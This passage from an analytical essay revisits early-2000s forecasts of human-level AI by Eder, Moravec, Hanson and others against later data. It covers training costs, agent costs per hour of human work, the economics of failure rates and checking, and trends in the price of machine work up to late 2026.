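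Yudkowsky himself distrusted the analogy. He wrote that the software needed for AI was not even vaguely like the brain's, and that the brain offered little guidance on how many parts a program would need. His 5-megabyte figure also describes a brain before it has learned anything. Moravec thought most human competence was unconscious and rested on terabytes of accumulated knowledge, and a single terabyte is 200,000 times that figure.

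In his June 2002 reply to Deering, Leitl also raised an objection that proved important. He wrote that Deering was confusing computing power with an intelligent system, and remarked that a kilogram of neurons suspended in liquid is not usually very intelligent. Leitl argued that even if Deering was right about the speed required, he had ignored the "bootstrap issue", which is that finding a program that runs on modest hardware may itself take an enormous amount of computing.

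### Moravec's case for hardware

Moravec held that AI improves as quickly as researchers get faster computers. On this view, programs would follow the hardware without much delay, as Eder's forecast required.

His evidence was historical. *AI's Sudden Boil*, the caption to one of his charts, describes how the price of a computer used in AI research fell from millions of dollars in 1960 to a few thousand in 1990. The gain went entirely into more and cheaper machines, so the power available to each program stayed at about 1 MIPS for 30 years. After 1990 the price per machine stopped falling and the power doubled every year, reaching 1,000 MIPS in 2000. Robots could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s, but by 1998 they were driving across the country.

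Chess was the exception, because computer companies lent their fastest machines for it and researchers built special chips. Chess programs therefore reached champion level well ahead of programs for everyday skills. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, expected those skills to follow once general-purpose computers overtook Deep Blue's specialized hardware. He recalled that McCarthy, by contrast, joked that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

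In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) asked whose hardware determined how fast AI progressed. If it was the typical researcher's, funders could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it was the fastest machine available to anyone, Moravec had to show that nobody in AI had used more than 1 MIPS before 1990.

Hanson also questioned the examples of chess, image analysis and speech recognition. Many researchers had avoided these problems because processor speed seemed to limit progress on them, and had instead chosen problems where progress depended on how much a program knew. A faster processor would not necessarily help with those.

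Moravec replied to Hanson that AI researchers had never had the money for a serious supercomputer and had got poor results from cheaper substitutes. In 1992 Moravec spent a sabbatical fitting a robot program to a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, while the computer on his desk ran at 20. He answered Hanson's question about knowledge by saying that human competence needed trillions of operations per second as well as terabytes of data. Hanson pointed out that faster hardware might not help anyone collect the data, so his question was still open.

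Moravec then built a small model in which a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year. He assumed that a workstation starts at 100 MIPS, that the price of computing halves every year, and that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. In this model, a thousand researchers with a workstation each succeed in year 20. If funders dismiss half of the researchers and give their computers to the rest, those who remain could succeed in year 19. Ten researchers, each with a supercomputer that costs $10 million a year, would have enough computing power in year 14.

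He didn't believe in the last case, because ten people could not get through enough trial and error. Hanson answered that the model had to include the number of trials, the cost of each, and how both depended on the number of researchers. Without some penalty for crowding, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Eder's 2002 forecast depends on something like this happening, since it allows no time between the hardware becoming affordable and the program working.

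### What training would have cost

Developers of current AI systems write a fairly short program that adjusts a large network of numbers until the network predicts its training data well. The finished network then does the work, rather than a program written by hand. A developer pays for the adjustment, called training, once per model. Eder priced only the running of the network, which costs money for every task.

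MIT FutureTech assumed that training a current leading model takes 10²⁶ operations and calculated what that would cost on hardware from three periods. For the two older machines, it added the purchase price to the cost of the electricity used over the machine's life, divided the total by the number of operations the machine could perform in that time, multiplied by 10²⁶ and adjusted for inflation.

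| Hardware | Speed assumed | Costs counted | Price of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1946 | 500 flop/s | $487,000 and nine years of power at 150 kW | about $9 billion trillion |
| Titan supercomputer, 2012 | 25% of 27,000 TFlop/s | $97 million and seven years of power at 8,200 kW | $12 billion |
| H100 chips, 2026 | 40% of 990 TFlop/s each | rent at $1.50 an hour | $105 million |

The price fell by a factor of about 720 billion between the first two rows (MIT FutureTech gives 719 trillion, which does not match its own totals) and by a factor of 114 between the last two. Much of the second fall comes from lower numerical precision, because Titan's speed is for 64-bit arithmetic and the H100's is for 16-bit. At the H100's 64-bit speed of 67 TFlop/s, training would cost about $1.6 billion, only a factor of eight less than on Titan. The 25 per cent figure for Titan is also uncertain, since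 MIT FutureTech relied on two AI models to check that it was reasonable.

Eder's 100 TFlop/s machine would need about 32,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Finishing within the machine's five-year life would take about 6,300 such machines, which would have cost $250 billion at his 2002 price or $19 billion at the crossover price of $3 million each. These figures assume that the machines ran at full speed throughout and that the first attempt worked.

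Every copy of the program can share the $19 billion cost, so it would not have made the machines uneconomic. Spread over 63,000 machines, it adds 10 per cent to the price of each. But there would have to be enough work for the machines to do the jobs of more than 300,000 professionals, and somebody would have to put up the money before the machines earned anything. Leitl's bootstrap issue was therefore a better objection than he could have known in 2002. Producing this kind of software takes thousands of times as much computing as the machine that runs it can do in its working life.

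The history also partly supports Moravec. MIT FutureTech argues that the main ideas came long before anyone could use them. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 how to predict English text from the words before it, and Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, the ancestor of today's artificial neurons, in 1957. Several people discovered early forms of the standard training method before it came into general use in the mid-1980s. In 1990 two pioneers of the field, Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr, blamed slow computers for keeping networks small.

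This relies partly on hindsight, since it picks out the ideas that later worked, and a researcher in 1960 could not have told them from the ones that didn't. MIT FutureTech answers that with faster computers, researchers would have found out sooner which ideas were promising. If so, Brown was right that the problem was algorithmic, but researchers needed more computing to solve it.

Events since 2012 have also partly answered Hanson, because the largest budgets appear to have mattered more than the typical researcher's computer. MIT FutureTech assumes that spending on computing for notable AI models grew by a factor of 1.5 a year until 2012 and 4.3 a year afterwards. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023.

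Moravec had half expected this, telling Hanson that "Microsoft or someone else" might decide to give its researchers far more computing power. When another commentator, David Villa, suggested spending $20 million on a supercomputer for AI, Moravec replied that it would take at least hundreds of millions and that too few people saw the point. He preferred to work patiently "towards AI around 2020".

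On Hanson's other question, collecting knowledge was a bottleneck separate from hardware. Training let faster hardware help remove it, but only because internet users had already written the text. MIT FutureTech notes that the hours they spent writing it would be extremely expensive to buy.

### What an hour of machine work costs

The cost of running AI can now be compared directly with wages. METR, which tests AI systems, rates an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps) by its time horizon, the length of task that the agent completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord used a METR chart in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* to calculate what agents cost per hour of human work. He divided the cost of a task at the limit of the agent's ability by the time a person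 would need for it.

In the chart, a human software engineer costs $120 an hour, close to the inflation-adjusted value of the $68.50 an hour behind Eder's break-even price. The last column below doubles Ord's figures because half the attempts fail. This assumes that an employer can spot failures at no cost and that each retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt.

| Agent | Task | Cost per hour of human work | Cost per successful hour |
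|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | at the length where it is cheapest | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| Grok 4 | near the limit of its ability | $13 | $26 |
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 | $26 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |
| o3 | at the length where it is cheapest | $40 | $80 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 | $700 |

An engineer costs about eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task. An agent's cost rises much faster than an engineer's as the task gets longer, until extra computing hardly helps. These agents were therefore far cheaper than an engineer on short programming tasks and more expensive on tasks near their limits. Ord suspected that METR's price estimates for OpenAI's models, o3 and GPT-5, were several times too high. If so, GPT-5 was probably cheaper than an engineer even on two-hour tasks, but it still failed half the time.

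The gap is also wide outside programming. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and agents on the same tasks from a range of occupations. The people charged an average of $24.79 per task. Agents built on two commercial models cost $0.94 and $2.39, or 96 and 90 per cent less. On the tasks that both people and agents completed, the agents took 88.6 per cent less time. But the cost averages cover all the tasks, including those the agents failed.

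Such comparisons depend on how evaluators price human labour. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) multiplies the time an expert needs by the median hourly wage for the occupation. This leaves out the benefits and overheads that Eder counted, so it understates what people cost an employer. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of office work, records both the human time and a market price for each task. Where no price exists, three experts estimate one.

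### Failures and checking

Machine work at a tenth of the human price saves nothing if a person has to redo it. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's collection of tasks from 44 occupations, therefore models an expert who asks AI for an output, reviews it, tries again if it is unsatisfactory, and does the task alone if the retries fail. In the cases it examines, this can save time and money compared with an unaided expert.

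For a single attempt, the condition can be written as:

**success rate needed = (cost of the machine's attempt + cost of checking) ÷ cost of a person doing the task**

If a task costs $24.79 by hand and $2.39 by machine, and checking takes a quarter as long as doing the work by hand, the machine pays for itself when more than 35 per cent of its attempts succeed. Even if the machine were free, the threshold would be 25 per cent. Once machine work is this cheap, a further fall in the price of computing matters less than better reliability or quicker checking.

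Better models can make checking harder. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports results from AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from simulated multi-week projects with thousands of emails, transcripts and data files. Weak models miss files or produce unusable documents, which a reviewer sees at once. Stronger models meet the obvious requirements but miss details that can only be found by combining several sources, so the reviewer may have to read the sources too.

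The best model in that test, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on 3 per cent of the tasks and cost over $31 per task. That comes to about $1,000 for each fully correct result. An employer might pay that for a substantial piece of work, but would also have to check about 33 outputs to find the correct one.

Epoch AI's staff have tested models on their own jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged models on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, using the standards they apply to colleagues. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average in October 2026. The following month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the newest from the same two companies, and none met the standard for an employee. These are small tests at one research organization,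 but they come close to Eder's question because well-paid professionals do this work and the judges know what they would accept.

The value of the task matters as well. *UpBench* (2025), which uses real freelance jobs, compares an AI working alone, an AI with human help and a person working alone. Each option is worth its success rate times the value of a good result, minus its cost. The value at which the dearer and more reliable option becomes the better choice is:

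**threshold value = difference in cost ÷ difference in success rate**

If the machine in the example above succeeds 60 per cent of the time and a person 95 per cent, the threshold is $64. Below that, the machine's extra failures cost less than the wages saved. In *UpBench*'s model, AI alone is best for low-value tasks, AI with human help for the middle range, and people alone where a failure would be very expensive. Brown's description of computers as amplifiers fits the middle range well.

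A cheaper model can raise the total cost. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of research on agents, points out that enough extra rework cancels the saving on each run.

### How fast machine work is getting cheaper

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated what it cost to run standard tests on AI models between April 2024 and November 2025. It multiplied the number of tokens (short pieces of text) each model read and wrote by the lowest price on the market, then estimated how fast the price of a given score fell among the models that offered the best value.

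The price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on a mathematics test. On SWE-bench Verified, the test closest to paid work, in which models fix faults in real software, the price fell by an estimated factor of 4.7 a year. That estimate is based on 13 data points, and its 90 per cent interval runs from a 32-fold annual fall to an annual rise of nearly 50 per cent.

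Gundlach and colleagues, from the same MIT group that credited hardware with most of the progress since the 1940s, estimate that hardware prices fall by 30 per cent a year. On a logarithmic scale, that explains only about a fifth of the improvement on the science questions. They attribute a little more to competition between sellers and the rest, about a factor of three a year, to better algorithms. For running a model of given ability, software has recently been improving much faster than the hardware Eder tracked.

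The best performance has meanwhile become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because these models were larger and produced longer reasoning. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI reported a faster fall in costs than Gundlach and colleagues. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, they found that the cost of reaching a fixed score on five tests had dropped by 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives their example of a science question that cost 30 cents to answer with o3 and 0.04 cents with another OpenAI model less than 18 months later. Emberson and Roodman warned that developers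 may train models for the tests, that good scores are not the same as useful work, and that few customers constantly switch to the cheapest model.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tried to build something closer to an official price index. He combined 21,024 list prices with a single scale of ability, estimated from 64 tests, to estimate how the price of a token from a model of constant ability changed between January 2025 and July 2026. It fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. The whole decline came from new models that were better than the old ones at similar prices. The index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

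Zhu found no reliable decline in the price of a completed task. An earlier version of his paper reported one, but he withdrew it. He had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses per task, from the summer of 2026, and had to assume it applied to all earlier months. His data covered 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's list of the cheapest, so he could not test their result either.

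| Measure | Period | Yearly fall in price | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware (used by Gundlach and colleagues) | recent trend | 30% | 23 months |
| Token from a model of constant ability (Zhu) | 2025–2026 | 40% | 16 months |
| Fixed score on science questions (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2024–2025 | 81% | 5 months |
| Fixed score on five tests (Emberson and Roodman) | since 2023 | 92% | 3 months |
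| Completed task at constant ability (Zhu) | 2025–2026 | none established | |

The price of a token can be a poor guide to the cost of a task. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it cut the price per token by 20 per cent. It also claimed that the model scored better than its predecessor on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Both figures come from OpenAI itself. If they are right, most of the saving came from using fewer tokens.

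Because the best agents were getting more expensive, Ord concluded that practical use would fall further and further behind what was technically possible. Epoch AI's *how persistent is the inference cost burden* argues the opposite, because any given level of ability gets very roughly 5 to 10 times cheaper each year. Both can be true. At Epoch AI's rate, the two-hour programming tasks that GPT-5 did for $120 an hour would cost $12 to $24 an hour a year later, while the best agents would by then be attempting longer tasks at high prices. Practical use would then lag by a year or two for each new kind of work. But this rate comes mostly from test questions, and nobody has yet shown that it holds for professional work.

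### The seven years

In 2003 Eder allowed seven years for putting affordable machines to use. Hardware reached the price he set for 100 TFlop/s in 2007 or 2008, so general machine engineers should have been well established by 2014 or 2015. Agents could not do an hour of programming for less than an engineer costs until about 2025, and even then they often failed. The gap between affordable hardware and cheap machine work was already more than twice as long as he expected, and by Epoch AI's standard it had not closed by November 2026.

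The result is less clear with his higher estimate of the brain's computing power. Hardware reached 3 cents per Gflop/s some time between 2017 and the mid-2020s, and adding seven years gives a date between 2024 and the early 2030s. The first useful agents appeared within that period, but most of it is still to come.

Most of the delay came before deployment, while developers learned how to build a machine that worked and waited for training to become affordable. Adoption may be quicker than Eder assumed, because a customer can pay for an agent by the token and switch to a better one the next month, without buying a cluster that loses value.

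If the $19 billion cost of training at the crossover price had halved every 18 months, it would have fallen to about $750 million by 2015, or $3 billion if the machines had sustained a quarter of their rated speed. By this rough estimate, seven years might have been enough for a developer who already knew what to train and was willing to spend that much on a single attempt. Even in 2023, Anthropic spent less than $750 million on computing over the whole year.
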